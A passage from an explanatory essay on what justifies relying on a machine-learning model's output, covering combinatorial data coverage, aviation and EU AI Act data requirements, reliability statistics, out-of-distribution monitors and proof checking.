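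The motorway on a clear day counts as fully covered at t = 2, although no training photograph has all three of its values.

### Are small combinations enough?

The number of combinations grows so quickly with t that testers can usually use only small values of t. Small values are often enough for ordinary software. Cody and Freeman (2023), in *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification*, cite research that attributes most software faults to interactions between two, three or four components.

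The 15-puzzle shows that this doesn't always hold for a trained model. The features are again the contents of the sixteen squares, and the table extends the earlier count for single squares to larger combinations from the solved board:

| Squares in the combination | Share of random boards that have it | Expected number in a million boards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 16 | 62,500 |
| 2 | 1 in 240 | 4,167 |
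| 3 | 1 in 3,360 | 298 |
| 4 | 1 in 43,680 | 23 |
| 5 | 1 in 524,160 | 1.9 |

The training data almost certainly included every combination of up to four squares from the solved board and about 85 percent of the combinations of five, but the model still gets that board wrong. A software fault often depends on a few settings, but a neural network's output can depend on all of its inputs at once.

### The rotated digits

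Cody and colleagues used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, to test whether coverage predicts errors. They trained a network on 9,000 upright digits, and it correctly identified 99 percent of 1,000 others. They then tested it on 10,000 digits rotated by 15 degrees, and on the same number at five larger angles up to 90 degrees.

Four features described each image. Two came from the label: which digit the image shows, and whether that digit contains a closed loop, as 0, 6, 8 and 9 do. The third was the image's average brightness, divided into four ranges.

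For the fourth feature, the researchers used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then reconstructs the image from that list. They reduced each list to two numbers, plotted the images as points in a square, divided the square into 25 equal regions, and used each image's region as the feature.

Four features give each image six pairs. An image counted as covered if all six occurred among the upright digits.

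| Rotation | Accuracy on all images | Share of images covered | Accuracy on covered images | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 95% | 98% | 96% | 81% |
| 30° | 75% | 96% | 76% | 51% |
| 45° | 44% | 83% | 49% | 18% |
| 60° | 27% | 79% | 31% | 10% |
| 90° | 17% | 68% | 21% | 9% |

The table leaves out 75 degrees, where the published image counts add up to more than 10,000, but the pattern there was the same.

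At every angle, the network did better on covered images, meaning those whose feature pairs had all occurred in training, so the score separates easier images from harder ones. But it is a poor predictor of whether an answer is right. The network was wrong on about half of the covered images at 45 degrees and on 79 percent of them at 90 degrees.

This is because the angle isn't one of the four features. If it were, every rotated image would contain a pair that never occurred in training, and none would count as covered. That would be a useful warning at 90 degrees but misleading at 15 degrees, where the network is right 95 percent of the time. The score doesn't match the network's accuracy whether or not the angle is included.

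Cody and colleagues found in early experiments that the correlation between coverage and error vanished if they left out the autoencoder region, since rotation hardly affects the other three features. The region alone wasn't enough either. When they treated every image in a region as uncovered if any image in it was uncovered, the accuracy gap between covered and uncovered images shrank. At 90 degrees of rotation it reversed, with 14 percent accuracy on covered images and 18 percent on uncovered ones.

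The score would also be hard to use on a new image, because five of the six pairs involve the digit or its loop. Both come from the correct label, which is what the network is supposed to predict.

### Which direction predicts error?

Cody and colleagues also calculated set-difference coverage for each angle as a whole. The share of training pairs missing from the rotated images rose steadily, from 4 percent at 15 degrees to 28 percent at 90, as accuracy fell. The share of pairs in the rotated images missing from training showed no such trend. It was 7 percent both at 15 degrees, where accuracy was 95 percent, and at 75 degrees, where accuracy was 20 percent.

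This is a problem for the argument that coverage makes a model trustworthy. The obvious score to use measures whether new inputs contain anything the training data lacked, and it did not track accuracy. The score that did track accuracy measures how many of the training pairs are missing from the new inputs, which makes it useless for a single input. One image contains only six of the 458 possible pairs, so nearly all the training pairs are missing from it, whatever it shows.

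The correlation also rests on only seven angles. Anything that changes steadily as the images turn, including the angle itself, would correlate with accuracy just as well. The comparison between covered and uncovered images at the same angle is better evidence.

### Does filling the gaps help?

If missing combinations cause errors, adding those combinations to the training data should reduce errors. Cody and colleagues compared a network trained on 9,000 digits rotated 15 degrees with one trained on 12,000 digits rotated 0, 15 and 30 degrees. They tested both on 30,000 digits rotated 30, 45 and 60 degrees.

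| Training angles | Uncovered test images | Accuracy on covered images | Accuracy on uncovered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 1,337 | 75% | 30% |
| 0°, 15° and 30° | 232 | 85% | 23% |

Overall accuracy rose from about 73 to about 85 percent. The paper presents this as support for designing training sets around coverage. But if 1,105 images had moved from the uncovered group to the covered one and accuracy within each group had stayed the same, overall accuracy would have risen by less than two points. Most of the gain came from images that count as covered under both training sets. The second network was also trained on a third more images, including some at one of the test angles.

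Cody and colleagues took the network trained on upright digits and trained it further on rotated ones. Using only images with missing pairs did not improve its accuracy at 60, 75 or 90 degrees, and mixing such images into a random sample gave worse results than the random sample alone. Drawing extra images from the whole regions where gaps occurred helped. The researchers suggest that isolated unusual examples distort what the network learns, while a wider sample from the same region does not.

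### The dispute over coverage scores

In *Structural coverage criteria for neural networks could be misleading* (2019), Li, Ma, Xu and Cao criticized coverage scores that count which states a network's internal units reach during a test. As Cody and colleagues report the argument, dividing all possible states into ranges creates a space in which natural inputs are sparse and adversarial ones are abundant. A tester who tries to fill this space will therefore mostly collect unnatural inputs. In initial experiments, Li and co-authors also found no correlation between a test set's coverage and the number of natural inputs that the network got wrong.

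Cody and colleagues reply that set-difference coverage avoids the first problem because it compares two sets of natural inputs and never counts combinations that occur in neither. They also say their digit results "clearly falsify" the second finding. The first reply seems right to me, but the second is too strong. The 2019 experiments measured activity inside networks, whereas the digit study measured features of the data. The correlation with error in the digit study therefore doesn't show that the 2019 scores also correlate with error, especially since it depends on including one particular feature.

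Later results vary by dataset. Cody and Freeman tested three simple classifier types on six public datasets on subjects such as wine, rice and breast cancer. Their score uses only the input features, so it doesn't require the correct label. For each classifier, they split the test examples into those it got right and those it got wrong, and calculated the share of training combinations missing from each group. The two shares differed in nearly every case, which they take as evidence that coverage can anticipate errors.

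However, the groups also differ in size. A classifier that is right 92 percent of the time on 762 test examples produces about 701 right answers and 61 wrong ones. Even if the errors fall at random, the group of 61 will contain fewer combinations, so more of the training combinations will be missing from it. This would explain why the difference reported in the paper grew with accuracy and was close to zero only for a classifier that was right 48 percent of the time, which makes the two groups almost equal in size.

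Cody and Freeman also tried to make the score less dependent on the dataset by transforming the features so that examples from different classes were further apart. Across six datasets and three sizes of combination, the best transformation increased the difference in ten of 18 cases, made no significant difference in five and reduced it in three, all for rice. They learned the transformations from all the data, including the test labels, which a developer wouldn't have for new inputs.

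### What aviation regulators ask for

In aviation, a dataset's coverage is judged against the operational design domain (ODD), the stated range of conditions in which a system is meant to work. For a camera that guides landings, this might include ranges of altitude, light and weather. Under the March 2024 guidance on machine learning from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), a dataset should be complete and representative. A dataset is complete if it sufficiently covers the entire ODD, and representative if its key characteristics have a similar distribution to those of the inputs expected in use.

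A test set that gives an accurate average may contain too few rare cases to measure performance on them precisely. Suppose 1 percent of landings happen in snow, and a system is right 99.5 percent of the time in clear weather and 80 percent of the time in snow. A representative test set of 10,000 landings has about 100 in snow and gives an average of 99.3 percent, the right figure for normal use. If 5,000 of the 10,000 landings are in snow, the test measures performance in snow far more precisely, but the average falls to 89.8 percent. To get both figures right, the developer has to report results for snow and clear weather separately or reweight them to match normal use.

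EASA's requirements concern different data:

| What the guidance asks for | Data it concerns |
|---|---|
| Completeness and representativeness | The training, validation and test sets, each separately |
| Coverage of the whole ODD | The test set |
| Measured performance for all pairs of ODD parameters | Results from testing the model |

Developers use the validation set to adjust settings during development. The last requirement is the most informative about reliability because it covers how well the model performs, not just whether examples exist. A model that meets it can still have failures that depend on three or more parameters.

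To check completeness, EASA suggests dividing the ODD into boxes, with one dimension for each parameter, and counting the data points in each box. It doesn't set a minimum count per box, and it says most assessments need extensive expert judgement. For images, it warns that simple parameters such as brightness may be too shallow, since nobody can list every possible background.

The guidance defines a "novelty" as an input that falls inside the ODD as written but would fall outside it if the developers had included a missing parameter. The rotated digits are novelties if the developers did not list angle as a parameter. Counting boxes cannot reveal this problem, because the boxes cover only the listed parameters.

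Developers may not check coverage at all. According to slides from EASA's *MLEAP Stakeholders Day Conference* (2024), which presented a research project on approving machine learning, completeness and representativeness "often go unaddressed" and few tools exist to assess them.

The 2024 guidance isn't binding. EASA (2026) lists two later steps: proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025 and a draft of the next version of the guidance in June 2026.

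### A collision-avoidance system

Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) propose a way to turn "coverage of the whole ODD" into a number in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*. They apply it to VerticalCAS, an experimental system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. The method measures coverage of the test scenarios that the system has already flown in simulation, not of its training data.

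They divided five variables into ranges, or bins:

| Variable | Range | Possible bins | Bins used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in altitude | −1,500 to 1,500 feet | 100 | 100 |
| Own vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 feet per minute | 32 | 32 |
| Other aircraft's vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 feet per minute | 32 | 1 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 seconds | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advice | Nine options | 9 | 1 |
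| All combinations | | 55,296,000 | 192,000 |

The other aircraft's vertical speed has a single bin because that aircraft flies level in all the scenarios. The previous advice also has a single bin because it doesn't describe the positions of the aircraft.

Two constraints then removed combinations that they considered impossible or harmless. The first concerns aircraft that are too far apart to collide. The aircraft can close a gap by at most 3,200 feet per minute, or about 53 feet per second, and a near-collision means passing within 100 feet. With τ seconds left, the largest altitude difference that still matters is therefore

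min(1,500, 100 + 53.3τ) feet.

At ten seconds this is about 633 feet, and from about 26 seconds the full range matters. The second constraint removed encounters in which the aircraft are already moving apart vertically. Together, the constraints cut the 192,000 combinations by 60 percent, to 76,416.

A combination counts as covered once it contains a single data point, and coverage is sufficient only when every remaining combination has one. The existing data had 1.97 million rows but covered 2,001 of the 76,416 combinations, or 2.62 percent, which shows that a dataset's size is a poor guide to its coverage. Stefani and colleagues point out that nobody had designed the scenarios in that data for coverage. The method's most useful result is probably its list of missing combinations, which engineers can turn into new scenarios.

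Stefani and colleagues say that the constraints discard no safety-relevant combination, but that claim depends on choices that the final percentage doesn't reflect. If the other aircraft could also climb or descend at full speed, the gap could close twice as fast, and the full altitude range would matter from about 13 seconds. The system's response may also depend on its previous advice, so one bin could combine cases it handles well with cases it handles badly.

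Another problem with the second constraint is that it treats aircraft that are moving apart as safe. A faulty system could still tell a pilot who is safely climbing away to descend, and a test set could reach 100 percent coverage without checking for that error.

Even a perfect list of combinations would not show whether the system gave the right advice. A combination counts as covered even if the simulated aircraft collide. If the advice was right, that one success still puts almost no limit on how often the system could fail elsewhere in the same bin. Stefani and colleagues describe coverage as "a structural prerequisite for, rather than a guarantee of, correct behavior".

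### What EU law requires

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act sets data requirements for systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. Training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's intended purpose. The data must also reflect the setting where people will use the system, and developers must look for gaps and for biases that could affect health, safety or fundamental rights. If a system doesn't involve training a model, these rules apply only to its test data.

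Article 10 of the EU AI Act doesn't define a coverage score or a minimum number of examples. It also requires data to be free of errors, which goes beyond coverage. Accuracy is a separate requirement, in Article 15, so under the Act, good data isn't proof of good outputs.

EASA proposed its own specifications for aviation in response to the part of the Act that contains Article 10. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article in the aviation training press, the agency explains that organizations would have to define each system's operational domain and ensure that training, validation and test data accurately represent it.

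The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its obligations apply in stages. Under the original timetable, Article 10 was to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026 and to AI in certain regulated products from August 2027. The European Commission proposed later dates in November 2025, and the Council of the EU (2026) has since drafted amendments to the Act. Developers should therefore check the amended text before relying on the original dates.

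## What would justify relying on a particular output?

A system can meet every data requirement in the EU's AI Act and still give a wrong answer, so a lawyer needs some other reason to rely on its summary of a particular lease. Philosophers ask more generally what must be true of a belief's source before someone is justified in holding the belief.

### A good record

Reliabilists hold that the source of an output must be reliable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), the best-known version is Alvin Goldman's, who argued in 1979 that a belief's justification depends on the process that produced it. On this view, people can be justified in believing a thermometer's reading without knowing how the thermometer works. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* argues that people generally treat machine learning this way, which would explain why they adopt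 models whose workings nobody can follow.

A model can reach a correct answer by a shortcut. In SimpleLogic, the answer was yes for 99.1 percent of rules-first puzzles with 15 facts, 58 rules and an average rule length within a narrow range. A model that only checked these figures and answered yes whenever they matched would be right about almost all such puzzles. Suppose one of them asks whether Alice is proud, and it does follow that she is. A simple reliabilist would say that the user is justified in believing the model's answer, even though the model never checked whether it follows from the facts and rules.

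Whether a model's record justifies relying on an output depends heavily on which outputs the record covers. The same model would be right only half the time on similar puzzles selected so that half the correct answers are "no". Any output belongs to many classes, such as everything the model produces, its answers to logic puzzles, or its answers to puzzles from this generator. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing between these classes the generality problem.

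In *Beyond transparency*, Durán keeps the reliabilist idea but looks for more than a record of accuracy. Durán's "computational reliabilism" holds that a person is justified in believing an output if a reliable algorithm produced it. Indicators of an algorithm's reliability can include its technical performance, such as accuracy and validation against real data. They can also include how well it fits established science and expert knowledge, and whether scientists and other communities have debated, tested and accepted it.

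Durán's main example is a 2016 network by Wu and Zhang that labelled ID photos as showing criminals or non-criminals. It was right about 95 percent of the time on about 1,850 photos. Durán argues that this accuracy doesn't justify believing that anyone is a criminal, because criminality is a socially constructed category and the prediction has no grounding in what is known about it. A simpler statistical objection is that about 40 percent of the photos showed people who were wanted or convicted. If 1 percent of a city's residents were criminals, and the network were right about 95 percent of criminals and 95 percent of non-criminals, only about 16 percent of the residents it flagged would be criminals.

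If a logician examined the puzzle model, Durán's indicators would count against it, since the number of rules is no reason to think that Alice is proud. But someone first has to discover that the model uses this shortcut, and its high accuracy doesn't reveal that. Durán accepts that no single indicator is decisive and leaves open how to weigh them when they conflict. Grote and colleagues add that the approach assumes a field with settled standards for using models, but that introducing models often disrupts those standards.

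### Could the output easily have been wrong?

Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, sets a higher standard, under which an algorithm is trustworthy only if its users are in a position to know that its outputs are correct. Knowledge requires more than justified true belief. If someone looks at a clock at 8:14 and it happens to have stopped at 8:14, their belief about the time is true, and it is justified because clocks are usually reliable. But they don't know the time, because they were right by luck.

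Vandenburgh uses the safety condition to explain what is missing. A belief is safe if it is true in all similar situations in which the person would hold it. The belief that it is 8:14, based on a stopped clock, is unsafe because the clock would still show 8:14 a minute later. A belief based on a model's output is safe if it is true in all similar situations in which the model gives the same output.

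The puzzle model's answer is unsafe too. Suppose the only proof that Alice is proud uses the rule "if happy, then proud", and we replace that rule with "if happy, then tall". The counts stay the same, so the model still outputs yes, which is now wrong.

Vandenburgh gives the example of a network that detects Covid in chest X-rays. Its positive and negative training images came from different collections, and it learned to use differences between the collections, such as the space above the patient's shoulders. Vandenburgh describes a test in which DeGrave and colleagues combined healthy lungs with background features from Covid patients' X-rays. The network performed worse on these images.

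Users can sometimes test a single output in the same way. The lawyer could change the notice period in the lease from six months to three and ask for a new summary. If the new summary still says six, the model probably got the first one right by luck. If it says three, that is good evidence that the model used the clause, though it doesn't show that the rest of the summary is right.

A safe model can still use irrelevant features. In one of Vandenburgh's examples, a model has to report whether x is 0 or 1, and also receives an irrelevant number y, which is 0 or 1 as well. It calculates

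z = x + 0.3xy

and reports 1 if z is above 0.5. The value of y affects z, but never enough to change the answer, so the model is always right. Evidence that a model used the wrong feature is therefore a warning, not proof that its output is unsafe.

Deciding which situations count as similar is harder. Vandenburgh points out that comparing the data isn't enough. If a patient stands a few centimetres to one side, many pixels change but the situation barely does. A hacker could also replace a healthy patient's X-ray with an exact copy of a Covid patient's, which is a far-fetched situation even though the pixels are identical to those in the original.

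The answer also depends on where people use the model. Suppose a detector diagnoses Covid in everyone who has Covid or SARS, and in nobody else. In a hospital where one in 1,000 of the diagnosed patients has SARS, 0.1 percent of the diagnoses are wrong. In a second hospital, where one in five has SARS, 20 percent are wrong. Vandenburgh argues that even a correct Covid diagnosis is unsafe in the second hospital, because the patient could easily have had SARS. Vandenburgh suggests that a situation may count as similar if it is probable enough, given the output. Safety then looks much more like reliability, since both depend on how often this output is wrong in this hospital.

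On Buijsman's view, as Grote and colleagues report it, justifying reliance on an output requires only that the model be reliable across a range of similar cases wide enough to rule out accidental success. Whether the puzzle model meets this standard depends on the range. It does if the similar cases are other rules-first puzzles with the same counts, where it is right 99.1 percent of the time, but not if they are versions of this puzzle with one necessary rule replaced, where it is always wrong. The need to rule out accidental success is a reason to include the altered puzzles, but it doesn't determine how much weight to give them.

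Vandenburgh argues that people need knowledge before they can stop investigating and act. For example, running 80 percent of a city's buses is not enough to make a company liable for a crash. This argument is convincing for a court but seems too strict as a general rule. People sensibly carry umbrellas when there is a 70 percent chance of rain, and a spam filter needs only a low error rate. How much evidence is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be and how hard it is to find out more.

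Some decisions also need a moral justification, and *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* argues that reliability can't provide one. For example, a defendant could reasonably object to a judgement based on the shape of their face, even if it were correct. The paper recommends surrounding the model's outputs with robust human processes.

### How much testing a claim needs

The most direct evidence of reliability is a long run of tests without a failure. Suppose a model gets all n test cases right. If the cases are independent and its true chance of failing on each is p, the chance of such a perfect run is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95 percent confidence, we set this chance to 5 percent:

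(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It is much tighter than Hoeffding's inequality when there are no failures. The exact equation gives these numbers:

| Claimed failure rate is below | Failure-free tests needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
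| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 |

One failure raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, and two raise it to 6.3. If a model fails once in 30,000 tests, the results therefore show only that its failure rate is below about 1.6 in 10,000.

As with Hoeffding's inequality, each group needs its own tests. If only 300 of 30,000 randomly chosen test documents are commercial leases, a model that makes no errors on the test could still fail on 1 percent of commercial leases.

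To support a claim that each of 20 groups has a failure rate of at most one in 10,000, a tester needs about 600,000 tests. Even then, a group whose failure rate is just above that limit has about a 5 percent chance of passing. If all 20 groups had failure rates just above the limit, the chance that at least one passed would be 64 percent. Keeping that chance below 5 percent takes about 60,000 tests per group, or 1.2 million in total.

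Someone also has to judge every answer. If a lawyer needs half an hour to check each summary, 30,000 summaries take 15,000 hours, or more than seven years of full-time work.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, add two warnings about software testing that also apply to models. First, test cases have to be statistically representative of real use, and the same program can be much more reliable for one user than for another. Second, a repair can introduce a new fault, so a safety-critical program needs a long period of failure-free running after each repair. Retraining can change a model's behaviour on many inputs at once, so an earlier version's clean record is weak evidence that the new version is reliable.

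### Failure rates too low to test

Some systems have to fail so rarely that testing can't show whether they meet the requirement. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system with a permitted failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission. A system that only just meets this standard would run for an average of about ten billion hours before failing. The expected time to see even one failure is:

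| Copies tested at the same time | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

By the rule of three, a claim with 95 percent confidence would take about three times as long, even without a single failure.

The requirement isn't absurd. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that even at one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one failure over 30 years.

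Finding and fixing faults doesn't solve the problem, because common faults appear first and the rare ones remain. In one project that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, total testing time after 40 failures was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 also recognizes that testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

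Testing is more practical for systems that handle few inputs and can run faster than real time. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's expected testing time falls to 1.32 years. Many uses of language models are closer to this than to flight control. But the tests would produce about 417 million answers, and Butler and Finelli point out that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it.

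### Familiar inputs and right answers

Besides testing a model before use, developers can add a monitor, a program that checks each input as it arrives and rejects those it classifies as unsafe. Many monitors are designed to detect inputs that differ from the training data, on the assumption that the model's outputs will be correct for familiar inputs and wrong for unfamiliar ones.

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that monitors should be judged by how many of the model's errors they catch. One of their examples is a network that is right about 93.7 percent of ordinary test images and 80.4 percent of the same images after brightening. For 10,000 images of each kind, this gives:

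| | Right output | Wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input (ordinary image) | 9,370 | 630 |
| Unfamiliar input (brightened image) | 8,040 | 1,960 |

A perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would reject the whole bottom row and accept the whole top row. It would catch 1,960 of the 2,590 errors (76 percent) and miss the other 630, but it would also reject 8,040 correct answers. It is unclear whether the brightened images should count as unfamiliar, since the network still gets most of them right.

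Guérin and colleagues looked for the same problem in 54 scenarios, combining two types of network with 27 sets of unfamiliar images. Some sets contained new kinds of object, others blurred, brightened or pixelated images, and others adversarial attacks. The researchers already knew which images were unfamiliar, so they could simulate a detector that identified them perfectly. With new kinds of object, this detector missed over 7 percent of the network's errors in more than half of the experiments. All the missed errors were on familiar images, because the network can't be right about objects for which it has no label, and the detector flagged every image of those. The detector missed an even larger share of errors with altered or attacked images.

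In a comparison of six real monitors, the one that caught the largest share of errors did not stand out at detecting unfamiliar images, which is the usual test. A developer who chose by that test could therefore pick the wrong monitor.

One of the networks got 127 of the 50,000 images in its own training set wrong, even though no inputs could be better covered. Developers usually fit a monitor to all the training images, treating them as examples of safe inputs. When Guérin and colleagues left out the images that the network got wrong, one monitor caught 77 percent of errors instead of 75 percent, and the share of its rejections that were real errors stayed at about 68 percent.

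Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that most detectors don't measure whether an input is unfamiliar. Some measure whether it produces unusual activity inside the network, and others measure how uncertain the network's prediction is. But a network trained to separate cars from trucks doesn't need to learn what makes a dog different from both. It may label a dog a truck with high confidence if the dog has some of the features that separate trucks from cars.

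In one experiment, researchers trained a network on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used a common detector to pick out images of dogs. The detector scored 0.537, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also tested 14 networks trained on ImageNet, using detectors based on each network's uncertainty. When set to accept 95 percent of familiar images, these detectors also accepted over 60 percent of unfamiliar ones on average.

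Larger models helped, but even with the largest network tested, no detector that relied on the network's internal features could reach 95 percent of the possible score on the hardest set of unfamiliar images. Training networks to give low confidence on unfamiliar images reduced one network's accuracy by over 10 percent on familiar objects in altered images.

These results are less damaging for a developer who wants to catch errors. Li and colleagues count it as a failure when a detector flags a familiar image because it shows several objects and the network's confidence is split among them. Guérin and colleagues would count the same warning as useful if the network then named the wrong object. But by either standard, a detector fails if it accepts an image of a dog that the network labels as a truck with high confidence.

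Schmaltz (2025), in *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations*, proposes a confidence score that depends on whether the model was right about similar training examples. It starts with the training example closest to the new input and works outwards, counting examples until it reaches one that the model got wrong or that has a different label from the new output. This count is q. A second number, d, runs from 1 for very close inputs to 0 for those farther away than any in a held-out set. If the model's raw scores for two labels are 2 and 0, its confidence in the first label is

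(2 + q)^(2d) / [(2 + q)^(2d) + 1].

With d = 1, this is 80 percent if q is 0 and 99 percent if q is 8. With d = 0, it is always 50 percent. Schmaltz, who works at Reexpress AI, reports that the method was more robust to unfamiliar inputs than existing ways of adjusting confidence scores.

Checking whether the model was right about similar training examples is better than only checking that such examples exist. But "similar" means similar in the network's internal representation, which may reflect a shortcut. Suppose a network has learned to treat ink marks as a sign of cancer, and it is given an image of a cancer that doctors did not mark. The closest training examples may all be unmarked, harmless lesions that it labelled correctly. The score would then be high even though the answer "harmless" would be wrong.

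### Errors that look like knowledge

Language models have the same problem with facts. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) studied errors caused by misleading associations, such as between a surname and a place of birth. They invented 20,000 people and varied how strongly surnames predicted other details, including birth city and employer. They tested whether common detectors could identify false answers. Some worked well when surnames predicted nothing, but most failed when a surname determined the detail 90 percent of the time.

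Many detectors depend on the model being less confident when it hasn't learned a fact. A model that hasn't learned a person's birth city, with no other clue, has to spread its probability over many cities. But if 90 percent of people with that surname come from one city, the model can give that city a probability of about 90 percent. It may then be about as confident as it is when it recalls a fact, even for the 10 percent who were born elsewhere.

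Training the models to say "I don't know" about unfamiliar people also worked less well when the associations were strong. Scaling the models from 100 million to a billion parameters didn't help.

Wang and colleagues then used real factual questions, grouped by how often Wikipedia articles mentioned both the question's subject and the model's answer. When the two appeared together more often, models including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 rated their answers as more certain and repeated them more consistently over ten attempts, even when the answers were wrong. The researchers tested a wider range of detectors on two open models. Most did barely better than chance in the group where subject and answer appeared together most often.

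This evidence is less clear than that from the experiment with invented people, because a subject and its correct answer also tend to appear in the same articles. It still shows why asking a chatbot the same question ten times is a poor check. Repeating the question can reveal random errors, but a strong false association produces the same wrong answer each time.

### Checking the output itself

For some tasks, a program can check the answer without examining the model. If a model gives 83 × 97 as a factorization of 8,051, one multiplication confirms it. A short program can also run the moves in a 15-puzzle solution and check whether the tiles end in order. Bhatia's model would still fail on the board one move from solved, but the program would reject its moves, so nobody would mistake them for a solution.

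Mathematical proofs are the clearest case, because a program can check a proof even if nobody had proved the result before. For example, a model might prove a conjecture that was still open when its developers collected the training data, and write the proof in a form that Lean, a proof-checking program, can read.

Lean checks that each step of a proof follows by fixed rules from definitions, axioms or earlier results, and rejects the proof if any step fails. The proof's validity doesn't depend on how it was produced, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote it.

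In this example, the training data could not have contained an established proof for the model to copy. It might contain definitions, related results and many other proofs that could help the model, but the reason to believe the result would be that the proof passes the check. An output can therefore be trustworthy even if the training data doesn't cover the solution.

Lean checks only the statement it receives, so people still have to check that it is the one they meant. Suppose someone wants to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but their definition of "prime" mistakenly includes every odd number. Lean will accept a trivial proof, because every such even number is 1 plus another odd number. Checking the definitions is usually much easier than checking a long proof, but it requires someone who understands the subject.

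Most checks are less strict than Lean, and how strict they need to be depends on how often the model is right. Suppose a reviewer accepts every right answer but also misses some of the wrong ones. If the model is right with probability p and the reviewer misses a share f of wrong answers, the share of accepted answers that are wrong is

(1 − p)f / [p + (1 − p)f].

| Model is right | Accepted answers that are wrong if the reviewer misses 1% of errors | If the reviewer misses one error in a million |
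|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 0.1% | 0.00001% |
| 10% of the time | 8.3% | 0.0009% |
| 0.1% of the time | 90.9% | 0.1% |

Good coverage helps because it tends to raise p. A quick human review may be enough for a common task that the model usually gets right. On a very hard problem, where nearly every attempt is wrong, most of the outputs that passed the same review would be convincing errors, so the user needs a check as strict as a proof checker.

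No program can fully check a lease summary, because a good summary depends on what matters to the client. The lawyer can ask the model to cite a clause for every statement and then compare each statement with the lease. That would catch a wrong notice period or an invented clause. The lawyer still has to read the whole lease to find out whether the summary left out something important.
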